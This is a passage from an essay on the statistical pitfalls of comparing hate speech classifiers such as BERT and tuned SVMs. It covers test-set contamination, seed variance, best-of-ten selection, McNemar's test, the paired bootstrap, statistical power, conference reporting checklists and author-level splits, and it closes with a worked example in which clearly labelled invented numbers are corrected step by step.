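Many hate speech datasets have been available for download with their labels for years, so a large language model may have trained on both the test posts and their labels. Edman and colleagues call this text-label contamination, and distinguish it from text contamination, where the model trained on the posts without the labels. They consider text contamination highly likely for social media posts. Text-label contamination would be far more serious and is harder to check. The original BERT trained on Wikipedia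 and books, so the problem mostly affects the newer models in the comparison.

Low zero-shot scores, such as GPT5-mini's 40.8 on HateXplain, are some evidence that the models have not memorised the labels. But fine-tuning might bring out knowledge that a prompt does not, so the fine-tuned models may still benefit from memorised labels. Test posts may also have leaked into HIPPO's training data, because its 36 training datasets often draw on the same platforms. Edman and colleagues describe removing duplicates from the training data, but that alone does not prevent a test post from one dataset from appearing in the training part of another.

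Comparing versions of the same base model avoids much of this problem because they start with the same pretraining data. For a comparison with BERT, the safest test set is either one the organisers have never published or a set of posts written after the language model's training data ends and labelled under the same rules as the training set.

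## Deciding whether a gap on one test set is real

Suppose a team has tuned both models properly, the split has no leaks, and BERT still scores 2 points higher than the SVM. The gap may be luck, because a different sample of test posts or a different random seed would have given different scores. If the team trained BERT ten times and reported the best run, the gap also includes the luck of that run. Using more test posts reduces the effect of the sample, and doing more training runs reduces the effect of the seed, but neither helps if the team reports only its best result.

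### How much 286 hateful tweets can show

A 20% test set from the Davidson data has 4,957 tweets, of which only about 286 are hateful. Suppose a model finds half of them, for a recall of 0.50. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured share *p* and its true value, and for *n* posts it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.25/286) = 0.030. About 95% of random test sets give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the 95% interval for recall is ±5.8 points. With a 10% test set, it is ±8.2 points.

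Macro F1 changes with recall. Suppose the model flags 286 tweets as hate, 143 of them correctly, so that its precision, recall and F1 for hate are all 0.50. On a luckier test set, it correctly flags 17 more hateful tweets, which raises recall by about 6 points. If the number of false alarms stays the same, the hate F1 rises to 0.54 and the three-class macro F1 rises by 1.4 points. If the 17 tweets replace false alarms, the hate F1 rises to 0.56 and macro F1 by 2.0 points. An unlucky test set can lower the score by about as much.

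Measured scores vary by about this much. In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) trained linear models on five random splits of the three-class Davidson data, with 143 hateful tweets in each test set. The standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) was 1.1 to 2.2 points for macro F1 and 3.3 to 7.8 points for the hate F1. Part of this variation comes from the training tweets, which also changed with every split.

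Malik and colleagues found that BERT beat the SVM by 10 points on this dataset, a gap far too large for such variation to explain. Such variation could explain the 2 points they gained by putting a CNN on top of BERT. Zia and Malik describe an even smaller gain from their shortcut connection, 0.09 points or a few tweets in a single run, as a slight improvement.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the split. The best configuration in Alve and colleagues' main experiment is a linear SVM with word and character n-grams, a tuned *C* and class weights. Its macro F1 averages 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.011. On the same three labels, Malik and colleagues' BERT scored 0.76 and their SVM scored 0.66. The gap of about half a point between Alve and colleagues' SVM and BERT is well within the variation between splits, but the two experiments used different splits and training setups,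 so this does not prove that the models perform equally well. A CNN that Alve and colleagues trained from scratch on their splits averaged 0.721, about 3 points below their SVM.

### What a different seed changes

The best evidence on fine-tuned BERT comes from *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (Muhamad and Sari, 2026). They fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT with six training objectives, using four seeds for each. The standard deviation of macro F1 across seeds was 0.2 to 0.5 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and up to 2.4 points when they came from different datasets.

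The differences between objectives were often just as small. On Reddit posts, ordinary fine-tuning of BERT averaged 83.7 and the new method averaged 84.1. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/4) = 0.35, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

Scores vary more in other setups. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (Masud, Khan and colleagues, 2024) combined five copies of BERT, each pretrained with a different seed, with three seeds for the output layers. On a two-class version of the Davidson data, the 15 runs had macro F1 scores from 0.745 to 0.792, a range of 4.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. On the larger Founta dataset, the range was only 1.6 points. All these runs kept BERT's own weights fixed and trained only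 the output layers, so the figures may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

Dataset size probably explains part of such differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances in accuracy over five seeds on general language tasks. These correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, and 0.3 on QQP, a very large one. No seed, including the supposedly lucky 42, was consistently better than the others.

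Sometimes a training run fails completely. *DefVerify* (2024) reports macro F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.825 on hateful and harmless posts that people wrote to fool classifiers, except for one seed. That seed scored 0.35, about the same as giving every post the same label. Including such a run in a five-seed average makes it 9 points lower than the average of the other four, so papers should list failed runs separately.

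A model's score can also stay stable across seeds while the posts it gets wrong change. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), the large version of DeBERTa had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recalls of both classes) of 0.79 to 0.80 on toxic comments with every seed, but a measure of how unequally its errors fell on different groups of people varied from 0.11 to 0.30.

Training with many seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which posts were sampled for the test set. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) tests BERT-based models for Turkish posts about stuttering with 20 seeds, always on the same 1,204 posts. If those posts happen to be easier for one model, that model has the advantage in all 20 runs.

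### The best of ten equal runs

If ten runs of a model differ only by luck and their scores follow a normal distribution, each run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or 0.50. The best of the ten therefore scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean half the time, and on average it scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

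| Equally good runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

If the standard deviation across runs is 1 point and a team compares the best of ten runs with a single run of the baseline, it can expect a gain of 1.5 points even if the two models are identical. Reporting the average of all runs removes this gain. Choosing a run on the validation set and scoring it once on the test set also removes it, though the baseline should get the same number of runs and the same tuning budget.

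Testing many differences has a similar effect. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports 72 tests of whether fine-tuning on Arabic texts such as poetry changed a model's accuracy, and five had a p-value below 0.05. If fine-tuning had no effect, one would expect 3.6 such results by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/72 ≈ 0.0007.

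Selection also happens between papers. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, point out that researchers define the state of the art as the best score on a standard split and seldom publish experiments that fail to improve on it. Some published improvements are therefore due to chance.

### McNemar's test on two classifiers

When two models classify the same test posts, much of their luck is shared, because a difficult post is usually difficult for both. Paired tests make use of this. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, on which an SVM has an accuracy of 0.90 and BERT 0.92:

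| | Hateful posts | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 43 | 842 | 885 |
| Only BERT right | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Only the SVM right | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 33 | 32 | 65 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 posts that exactly one model classified correctly. If the models were equally accurate, each would be like a coin toss, and BERT would be right on about 25 of them. The probability that 50 tosses split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15, in either direction, is 0.007. This is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

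The same accuracies can lead to a different result. If BERT alone had been right on 70 posts and the SVM alone on 50, the gap would still be 2 points, but the p-value would be 0.08. Readers therefore cannot run the test if a paper publishes only the two accuracies.

For the hateful posts alone, the counts are 17 and 7, and the p-value is 0.06. BERT's recall of 0.60 is 10 points higher than the SVM's, but with 100 hateful posts, even a gap that large is not quite significant.

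### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test compares shares such as accuracy or recall, so it does not apply to macro F1. The paired bootstrap works for any score:

1. Draw 1,000 posts at random from the 1,000 test posts, putting each one back before the next draw. Some posts come up several times and others not at all.
2. For every post drawn, take its label and the stored outputs of both models.
3. Calculate both macro F1 scores on this sample and subtract one from the other.
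4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

In the example, the SVM's macro F1 is 0.722 and BERT's is 0.778, a gap of 5.6 points. The bootstrap interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 9.6 points. It excludes zero, so the difference is significant.

Separate intervals for the two models would have hidden this because they overlap. The SVM's runs from about 0.68 to 0.77 and BERT's from 0.73 to 0.82. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) warns that overlapping intervals do not by themselves establish that there is no difference, but many readers would take the overlap to mean that the models perform equally well.

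The paired interval is narrower because both models are tested on the same posts, so chance differences between samples tend to move both scores together. If a sample contains many of the 33 hateful posts that both models missed, both scores fall and the gap hardly changes. If the team had tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 posts, the interval would have been about ±6.3 points instead of ±4.0, and it would have included zero.

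If a test set contains retweets, the resampling should draw whole groups of identical posts, as Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) do in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

Both tests treat the two trained models as fixed. A significant result is evidence that this BERT model beats this SVM on similar posts, but a BERT model trained with a different random seed might not.

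### Why ten folds are not ten experiments

The ten scores from ten-fold cross-validation are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Each training set contains nine of the ten parts of the data, and any two training sets share eight of those parts. If an unusual group of training posts favours one model, it does so in nearly every fold.

An ordinary paired t-test divides the average difference between the models by its standard error, *s*/√*k*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *k* is the number of folds or splits. The flaw is clearest with repeated random splits, because a team could make this standard error as small as it liked by splitting the same 24,783 tweets more times, without labelling any new ones.

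A common correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, adds a term that does not shrink:

*t* = average difference / (*s* √(1/*k* + *n*test/*n*train)),

where *n*test and *n*train are the numbers of test and training posts in one split. With 80% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the added term is 0.125. The standard error is then 1.27 times as large as in the ordinary test for five splits, 1.5 times for ten and 3.7 times for a hundred. The correction is an approximation, but it is much closer to the truth than assuming independence.

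The choice of significance test can decide whether a result looks convincing. Alve and colleagues compared a one-step logistic regression with a two-step version that first separates offensive tweets from the rest and then divides the rest into hateful and harmless. The two-step version scored about 1 point lower. A bootstrap on the pooled predictions from all five test sets gives a p-value of 0.007, while a paired t-test over the five splits gives 0.07, or about 0.13 with the correction.

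The bootstrap result is too optimistic because it leaves out the variation between training sets. It also counts some tweets more than once because the random test sets overlap. The 12,395 pooled predictions cover only about 10,100 different tweets. The conclusion may still be right, because the two-step version also did worse with an SVM, with a CNN and on a second dataset.

### Standard splits, random splits and new posts

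Researchers disagree about which split to use. Gorman and Bedrick argue against relying on a single standard split. They retrained six programs that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, each of which was reported to have the best results when it was published. On the standard split of a collection of news articles, each program was significantly better than its predecessor, and the ranking matched the one in the original papers.

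They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, with a Bonferroni correction. Most rankings held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over an older program, LAPOS, was significant in only one of the 20. On a second version of the data, relabeled by a single annotator, the Stanford tagger had no significant lead in any split, and LAPOS was ahead in 14. The Stanford tagger's original lead of about a tenth of a percentage point was significant on one test set of nearly 130,000 words, but that was not enough to establish the ranking. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) use cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that one program is better than another or that the two are practically equal.

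Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are still too easy, because the test sentences come from the same collection as the training sentences. For seven language tasks, they compared random splits with new samples from similar sources, such as other newspapers or later tweets. In one task, a classifier on top of BERT had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on sentences from newly collected books.

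Rankings also changed with the test data. A word-labelling program scored 0.962 on random splits with an extra output layer and 0.952 without it. On articles from another news agency, the version without the layer was significantly better, scoring 0.930 against 0.927. The version with the layer might have scored higher on each of twenty random splits and still done worse on the other agency's articles.

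Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets. If those are not available, they suggest deliberately uneven splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Across their tasks, such splits predicted scores on new samples better than random splits did, although both kinds of split often overestimated those scores.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different risks. Repeated random splits show whether a ranking depends on one draw of posts, while a second dataset shows whether it holds for posts from elsewhere. Studies of hate speech detection need both checks, because any single random split of the Davidson data is one of many equally valid ones, and repeated random splits still leave the same authors in the training and test sets.

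### Too few posts to find a real gain

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which describes software for such tests, notes that researchers in language processing rarely calculate power, while psychologists and medical researchers consider doing so good practice.

For McNemar's test, a simple formula gives the number of posts needed for a power of 80%:

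*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / *g*²,

where *g* is the true gap and *d* the share of posts that exactly one model classifies correctly. Suppose that BERT's recall on hateful tweets is truly 5 points higher than the SVM's and that *d* is 0.20. The test set then needs 7.85 × 0.20/0.05² = 628 hateful tweets. For a gap of 3 points it needs 1,744, more than the 1,430 in the whole Davidson dataset.

A 20% test set contains 286 hateful tweets, which gives a little under 50% power to detect a 5-point gap and about 20% power to detect a 3-point gap. Ten-fold cross-validation helps because every hateful tweet is in a test set once, but the folds are not independent.

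Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 286 hateful tweets and *d* at 0.20, an observed gap must be at least 5.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is 3 points, every significant result in BERT's favour overstates it by more than 70%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds such underpowered experiments widespread in language processing and warns that significant gains from small samples tend to exaggerate or even reverse the true effect.

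### Showing that two models are equally good

A high p-value is not evidence that two models are equal. If an SVM scores 2 points below BERT and the interval for the gap runs from −1 to 5 points, the SVM may be just as good or clearly worse. To support a claim that the simpler model is good enough, a team has to choose an equivalence margin before testing, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within that margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

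Piccolo and colleagues used a margin of 2 points of macro F1 to compare models that recognise emotions in social media posts. They later found that the best and worst of three seeds of their fine-tuned models also differed by about 2 points on average. They classify each comparison as equivalent, different or inconclusive. A system that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was equivalent to GPT-6 Luna itself. The two classified most posts alike, so the interval for the difference between their scores was only 1.2 points wide.

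The comparison between fine-tuned models and models with no training on the task was inconclusive. The best untrained models were about 1 point behind on average, but the gap could have been 4 or 5 points, even with 12,633 test posts across ten datasets. If the true difference were zero, the test sets would have needed to be four to seven times as large to show it with 80% power. Comparisons between SVMs and BERT have the same problem. The two often make different mistakes, and few hate speech datasets are large enough to show that they are equivalent within 2 points.

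### One fixed split against ten folds

Two papers show how much an experiment's design affects what readers can check. In *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) used one fixed split of the Davidson data and merged the hate and offensive classes. They kept only the training tweets with the highest total TF-IDF values and added slang terms to BERT's vocabulary.

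| Training tweets kept | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| all, ordinary BERT | 0.9627 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.9645 | 0.938 |
| 75% | 0.9667 | 0.940 |
| 70% | 0.9637 | 0.936 |
| 65% | 0.9641 | 0.937 |
| 60% | 0.9635 | 0.936 |
| 50% | 0.9586 | 0.925 |

The best version of Desai and colleagues' model is 0.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary BERT. It classified 20 more of the 4,957 test tweets correctly, finding 22 more abusive tweets but misclassifying two more harmless ones. They report no repeated runs, confidence intervals or significance tests.

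Readers can partly reconstruct McNemar's test from the published scores. Ordinary BERT made 185 errors and the best version made 165. This difference of 20 is significant only if there were fewer than about 95 tweets that one model classified correctly and the other didn't. The two models would then have to share at least 128 errors, more than three quarters of the better model's total. Two versions of BERT could overlap that much, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether these two did.

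Even a significant result would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the 75% level was selected as the best of six on the test set. Five of the six levels beat ordinary BERT, but all were compared with the same single run of it. If that run scored low by chance, all five would look better by comparison.

The paper's other claim, that BERT can train on less data without losing accuracy, has better support. Training on 75% of the tweets took 27% less time. The 90% interval would exclude an accuracy loss of more than about 0.2 points even if the two models had no errors in common, which would make the interval as wide as possible. This result applies only to these two trained models, and training with another seed could change it.

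Mou and Lee (2024), in *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework*, report averages and standard deviations over ten folds. They combined 59,455 messages from five datasets. Their new model feeds BERT's word vectors into a recurrent network that calculates with four-part numbers called quaternions. A second version also trains on copies of posts with one group's name swapped for another's, with a penalty if the output changes.

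| Model | Average macro F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' model | 0.826 | 0.037 |
| Waseem and Hovy's model | 0.849 | 0.007 |
| BERT | 0.872 | 0.003 |
| Best earlier model | 0.874 | 0.005 |
| New model | 0.922 | 0.005 |
| New model with swapped group names | 0.927 | 0.009 |

The lead of about 5 points over the best earlier model is not due to chance. It is roughly eleven standard errors, even after correcting for overlapping training sets.

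The quaternions do not explain the gap, though. When Mou and Lee replaced them with an ordinary recurrent network, the score on one fold was still 0.919, while an older recurrent model using the same kind of BERT vectors averaged 0.870 over the ten folds. The rest of the framework may account for the difference, or the older models may have had less tuning. A significance test cannot show whether a gap comes from a better model or a weak baseline. One of the five datasets also contains only hateful messages, so every model can raise its score by recognising where a message came from.

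Mou and Lee describe the half-point gain from swapping group names as significant, with a p-value of 0.05 from a one-sided t-test. With the correction, the p-value is about 0.13. Their results are also mixed across platforms, with the version without swapped names scoring slightly higher on forum posts.

With about 5,950 test messages per fold, chance differences in which messages each fold contains should alone produce a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points for the stronger models. BERT's 0.3 is in that range. The final model's 0.9 is more than twice what chance should produce, so its training is probably less stable. The 3.7 points for Davidson and colleagues' model suggests that it failed in at least one fold, in which case its average understates what it can do.

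The half-point gain from swapping names is close to the 0.65 points of macro F1 that Desai and colleagues gained with their best filter. Readers had enough information to question a gain this small when it was measured over ten folds, but not when it was measured on a single split.

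## What a paper should report

Readers can check a gain only if the paper reports the numbers they need. When Scherp and colleagues compared published text classifiers, they excluded at least ten papers that used unusual splits, three that changed the number of classes and three that did not report a split. Those papers may contain real progress, but nobody can compare their scores fairly with the rest.

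The items below follow the order of a fair comparison. Each one exposes a different kind of false gain.

| What to report | False gain it exposes |
|---|---|
| Dataset version: source, download date, posts per class | a score from an incomplete copy, such as the Waseem data with 17 racist tweets left |
| Label mapping: which original labels went into which class | an easier task, such as the Davidson data without the offensive tweets |
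| Split files, with counts of repeated posts and shared authors | a model that memorised posts or recognised their writers |
| Scores of a constant answer and a lookup table | a high score that takes no skill |
| A tuned linear baseline | a lead over an SVM with default settings |
| Search ranges, number of trials and validation scores for every model | extra tuning for the new model |
| The score of every seed, including failed runs | the best of ten runs against one run of the baseline |
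| Precision, recall and F1 for each class | a gain in the largest class only, or one from a better threshold |
| An interval for the paired difference | a lucky sample of test posts |
| A score on a second dataset, without further training | a gain that depends on one dataset's authors or labelling habits |
| Computing time for all runs | a small gain that needs many times the computing power |
| Code and saved predictions | scoring mistakes and swapped classes |

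A checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file, identifies the dataset version more reliably than a description does. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, so two teams can compare checksums to check whether they have the same copy of the Davidson data. The split file then needs only a row number and the word "training", "validation" or "test" for each post.

Saved predictions are the easiest item for papers to add. They can go in a file with one row per test post, giving the post's number, its label and the outputs of every run. A 20% test set from the Davidson data has 4,957 rows. Three models, each run with five seeds and giving a number for each of three classes, produce 45 numbers per row, or about 223,000 in total, which take up a few megabytes. The file doesn't need the text of the posts, so it stays usable when tweets disappear.

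With a file of predictions, a reader could run McNemar's test on Desai and colleagues' 20-tweet gain, or look up which class an F1 of 0.893 belongs to instead of inferring it from accuracy. Readers also need the code, because predictions can't reveal poor tuning or leakage. A model that trained on the test posts would look very good from its predictions alone.

### What the conferences ask for

Several conferences have reporting checklists. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language-processing conferences, has authors complete one when they submit. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. The *Reproducibility* guidance for IJCAI 2026, a general AI conference, includes a checklist that authors need not submit, but reviewers use it to grade a paper "convincing", "credible" or "irreproducible".

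| Item | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS | IJCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | yes | yes | no |
| Splits | number of posts and details | yes | no |
| Tuned baselines | no | no, but asks for scripts that run the baselines | no |
| Hyperparameter search | the search and the best values | how the authors chose the values | number and range of values, for the top grade |
| Seeds | whether a score is a single run, an average or the best | which source of variation the error bars capture | no |
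| Uncertainty | error bars or similar statistics | error bars, intervals or tests for the main claims | no |
| Computing cost | total for all experiments | each run and the total, including failed experiments | hardware, if speed matters |
| Release of code | no | encouraged | for the top grade |
| Label mapping, scores for each class, second dataset, saved predictions | no | no | no |

AAAI also had a checklist for its 2026 conference and allowed extra pages for it. AAAI used the checklist to ask for the number and range of hyperparameter values tried and for a statistical test of any improvement.

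The questions on these lists are mostly about whether a paper contains certain information, and seldom about whether the comparison was fair. A team could leave its SVM at the default settings, train its new model ten times, and report the best run. If it disclosed all of this, it could truthfully answer "Yes" to every question about experiments on the ACL Rolling Review form. A "No" with a reason is also acceptable on that form, and NeurIPS has much the same rule. IJCAI tells reviewers not to treat missing code as a key reason for rejection.

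The language-processing checklist has become less specific about hyperparameter search. The version from 2020 and 2021, analysed in *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), had separate items for the number of search trials, the bounds of each hyperparameter, the method of choosing values and the validation score behind each test score. The current version has a single question about the search, with the details requested in its guidance, so authors can more easily answer "Yes" after describing only part of the search.

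Many of these items go back to Dodge and colleagues. They demonstrated their formula for the expected best validation score on movie-review sentences with five sentiment labels, using 50 random settings each of a logistic regression and a CNN. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, but the CNN overtook it with more. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the two final scores. Dodge and colleagues also estimated the budgets behind two published papers. The baselines in one appeared to have had too little tuning. Matching the reported result in the other would have taken about 18 days on one graphics processor, which the paper didn't mention.

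ACL Rolling Review now lists expected validation performance as one of several useful tools but does not require it. Teams that use it should choose the estimator carefully. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original estimator is biased, found that it tends to underestimate performance, and derived an unbiased one.

The bias can change which model ranks higher. In the invented example of five BERT and five CNN settings, the original formula gives 0.723 for BERT and 0.728 for the CNN after two trials. Averaging the better score from each of the ten possible pairs of different settings removes the bias and puts BERT ahead, with 0.742 to the CNN's 0.730.

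### Do authors comply?

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand and found that none contained everything on their list. Magnusson and colleagues later examined checklists from 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. For eight of ten items, a larger share of authors claimed to report the information than had reported it in the 2018 papers. After that initial rise, the rates hardly changed from one conference to the next.

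The rise is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the later figures are the authors' own answers. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, and the share fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked. Papers with more "Yes" answers were also accepted more often, except those that answered "Yes" to everything, which did worse than the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors had just clicked through the form. (Dodge helped to write both the checklist and this evaluation of it.)

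According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), completed checklists now appear with accepted papers, and misleading answers can lead to rejection. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), Jinnath and Zhao collected the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. Authors answered "Yes" more often to questions on reproducibility than to those on ethics. Of the 1,809 checklists from the main track, 281 contain contradictory answers. In 50 of these, authors said they had run no experiments, or that the question did not apply, and then answered "Yes" to a question about their experiments.

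Jinnath and Zhao also call 44.9% of the explanations for a "No" inadequate because they have ten words or fewer. That figure is probably too high, because one of the paper's own example explanations, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words.

Both studies measure what authors say they report. Jinnath and Zhao found that some papers cited a section that did not answer the checklist question, but they left a full check of the "Yes" answers to later work. Neither study tested whether papers that report more have more reproducible results. Checklists have probably led authors to report more, but it is unknown whether they have made results more reliable.

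### Disclosing who wrote what

Researchers can't keep the same author from appearing in both the training and test sets without some information about who wrote the posts. Arango and colleagues call it urgent to disclose how posts are distributed across users, and would accept a simple statement that many messages come from the same people. The HatEval organisers refused to share user identifiers, citing privacy and their focus on language rather than users.

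The argument about language supports disclosure, because testing a model on authors who are not in its training data shows whether it learned anything about the language of hate or only recognises the writers.

The privacy argument is stronger. People can often find the author of a tweet by searching for its text. If the dataset links that tweet to 200 others by the same author, one search identifies who wrote them all. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells researchers to minimise the exposure of personal information in datasets unless the people concerned have consented.

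Even a summary giving the number of authors in each class and the share of posts by the most prolific one would help a lot, and it would not link any post to a person. In the copy of the Waseem data that Arango and colleagues used, 491 accounts wrote the sexist tweets, with one account writing 44% of them, and eight accounts wrote the racist tweets, with one writing 96%. If the original release had included these figures, every later team could have seen how unevenly the tweets were distributed across authors.

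Researchers who want to make their own splits need to know which posts share an author, but not who the author is. ACL Rolling Review suggests one-way hashes, which turn a user name into a code that nobody can directly convert back. Hashes protect public accounts poorly, because anyone with a list of user names can hash them all and look for matches. Random numbers are safer if the organisers delete the list linking them to user names.

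A separate number for each author would still link all of one person's posts, so each numbered group should contain many authors. Suppose the organisers had randomly assigned the people who wrote HatEval's 13,000 English tweets to 20 groups of about 650 tweets. Any split that keeps groups whole also keeps each author's tweets on the same side. If someone wrote ten tweets, only nine of the other 649 in the group are theirs, or 1.4%, so the group number reveals very little. This protection fails for a person who wrote most of a group's tweets, as the two Waseem accounts would have.

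Ready-made splits reveal even less. The organisers keep the identifiers, divide the authors into five parts and publish only which part each post belongs to. Other researchers can't verify the division, so the organisers should also publish the script and the number of authors per class in each part. This looks like the best compromise for datasets such as HatEval, whose organisers could still do it if they have kept the identifiers.

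### Too expensive, or the wrong target?

Most of the items only require a team to write down or save what it has already produced. Dodge and colleagues likewise stress that their proposals concern reporting, not extra experiments. Tuning and training with several seeds require the most computation. At five minutes per run, trying 18 BERT settings and then running the best one ten more times takes 140 minutes. For a language model with 27 billion weights, 28 training runs would be too expensive for many university teams.

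A team with limited computing resources can try fewer settings, provided that the baseline gets as many trials as the other models and the paper reports the number. NeurIPS allows papers to omit error bars if computing them would take too much computation. Even then, the team can report a paired confidence interval, which takes very little extra computation because it needs only the predictions from one run per model. The paper should mention that this interval leaves out the variation between seeds.

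Fortuna and colleagues doubt that benchmark scores are the right target. The same word can be a slur or a reclaimed term depending on who uses it, which the text alone often doesn't reveal. A majority vote among three annotators turns their disagreement into a single "correct" label. Online language also changes quickly, so an old test set may no longer resemble current posts. They conclude that current models can't detect hate speech without harming marginalised communities. On this view, a platform can infer very little from a carefully measured 1-point gain about whose posts the model will wrongly remove.

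This objection is largely right for a platform deciding whether to use a model, and better reporting doesn't remove it. But part of Fortuna and colleagues' case against current models depends on leakage that Arango and colleagues found by closely checking benchmark scores. Saved predictions would also let others count false alarms on posts with reclaimed slurs.

A paper can also adopt some of their recommendations. It can state which country, groups and definition of hate its labels assume, and it can run a test suite, a set of posts designed to probe particular weaknesses. Precise intervals may still make a benchmark look more authoritative than its labels justify.

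### A minimum for a small team

A team with one graphics processor and little time could do the following:

1. Give the class counts, the label mapping and the checksum of the data file.
2. Remove duplicates and publish the split.
3. Report the score of a constant answer and of a linear SVM tuned over the 108-setting grid.
4. Try six settings each for BERT and the new model, and choose on the validation set.
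5. Train the best setting of each with three new seeds and report all the scores.
6. Publish the predictions, the scores for each class and a paired interval.

The SVM takes about nine minutes. Each neural model needs nine five-minute runs, or 45 minutes, so everything together takes less than two hours. Testing on a second dataset with compatible labels adds only a few minutes because it involves no training. A team that can't do everything on the list should start with the SVM and the predictions. Running the SVM reveals one of the most common faults, and other people can calculate many of the missing scores from the predictions.

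### One experiment, reported twice

Suppose a team adds a layer to BERT and tests it on 2,000 posts, 200 of them hateful. All the numbers here are invented. The paper might contain this table:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| SVM | 0.69 |
| BERT | 0.74 |
| New model | **0.78** |

The 4-point gain over BERT looks solid. But the test set contains retweets of training posts, BERT had one setting while the new model had 18, and 0.78 is the best of ten runs. Correcting these faults one at a time gives the following macro F1 scores:

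| Correction | BERT | New model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.740 | 0.780 | 4.0 |
| replace the retweets with new posts | 0.730 | 0.765 | 3.5 |
| try 18 settings for BERT too | 0.745 | 0.765 | 2.0 |
| report the average of ten seeds for both | 0.745 | 0.755 | 1.0 |

The new model had memorised slightly more of the repeated posts, so its score fell more when they were removed. Tuning then raised BERT's score by 1.5 points. The last 1 point of the correction is the expected gain from choosing the best of ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

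The full table would look like this, with averages over ten seeds for the two neural models:

| Model | Settings tried | Hate precision | Hate recall | Hate F1 | Macro F1 (range over seeds) | Macro F1, second dataset | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hateful" | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.44 | – |
| Linear SVM | 108 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.725 | 0.58 | 9 min |
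| BERT | 18 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.745 (0.735–0.755) | 0.62 | 140 min |
| New model | 18 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.755 (0.745–0.765) | 0.61 | 224 min |

*New model minus BERT: 1.0 point of macro F1, 95% interval from −1.4 to 3.4 (paired bootstrap over test posts, scores averaged over seeds).*

Random seeds probably don't explain the remaining 1-point difference, because the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of only about 0.3 points. The choice of test posts could easily explain it, since the interval includes zero. On the second dataset, BERT is 1 point ahead. The tuned SVM is now 3 points behind the new model instead of 9, and it needed a twenty-fifth of the computing time.
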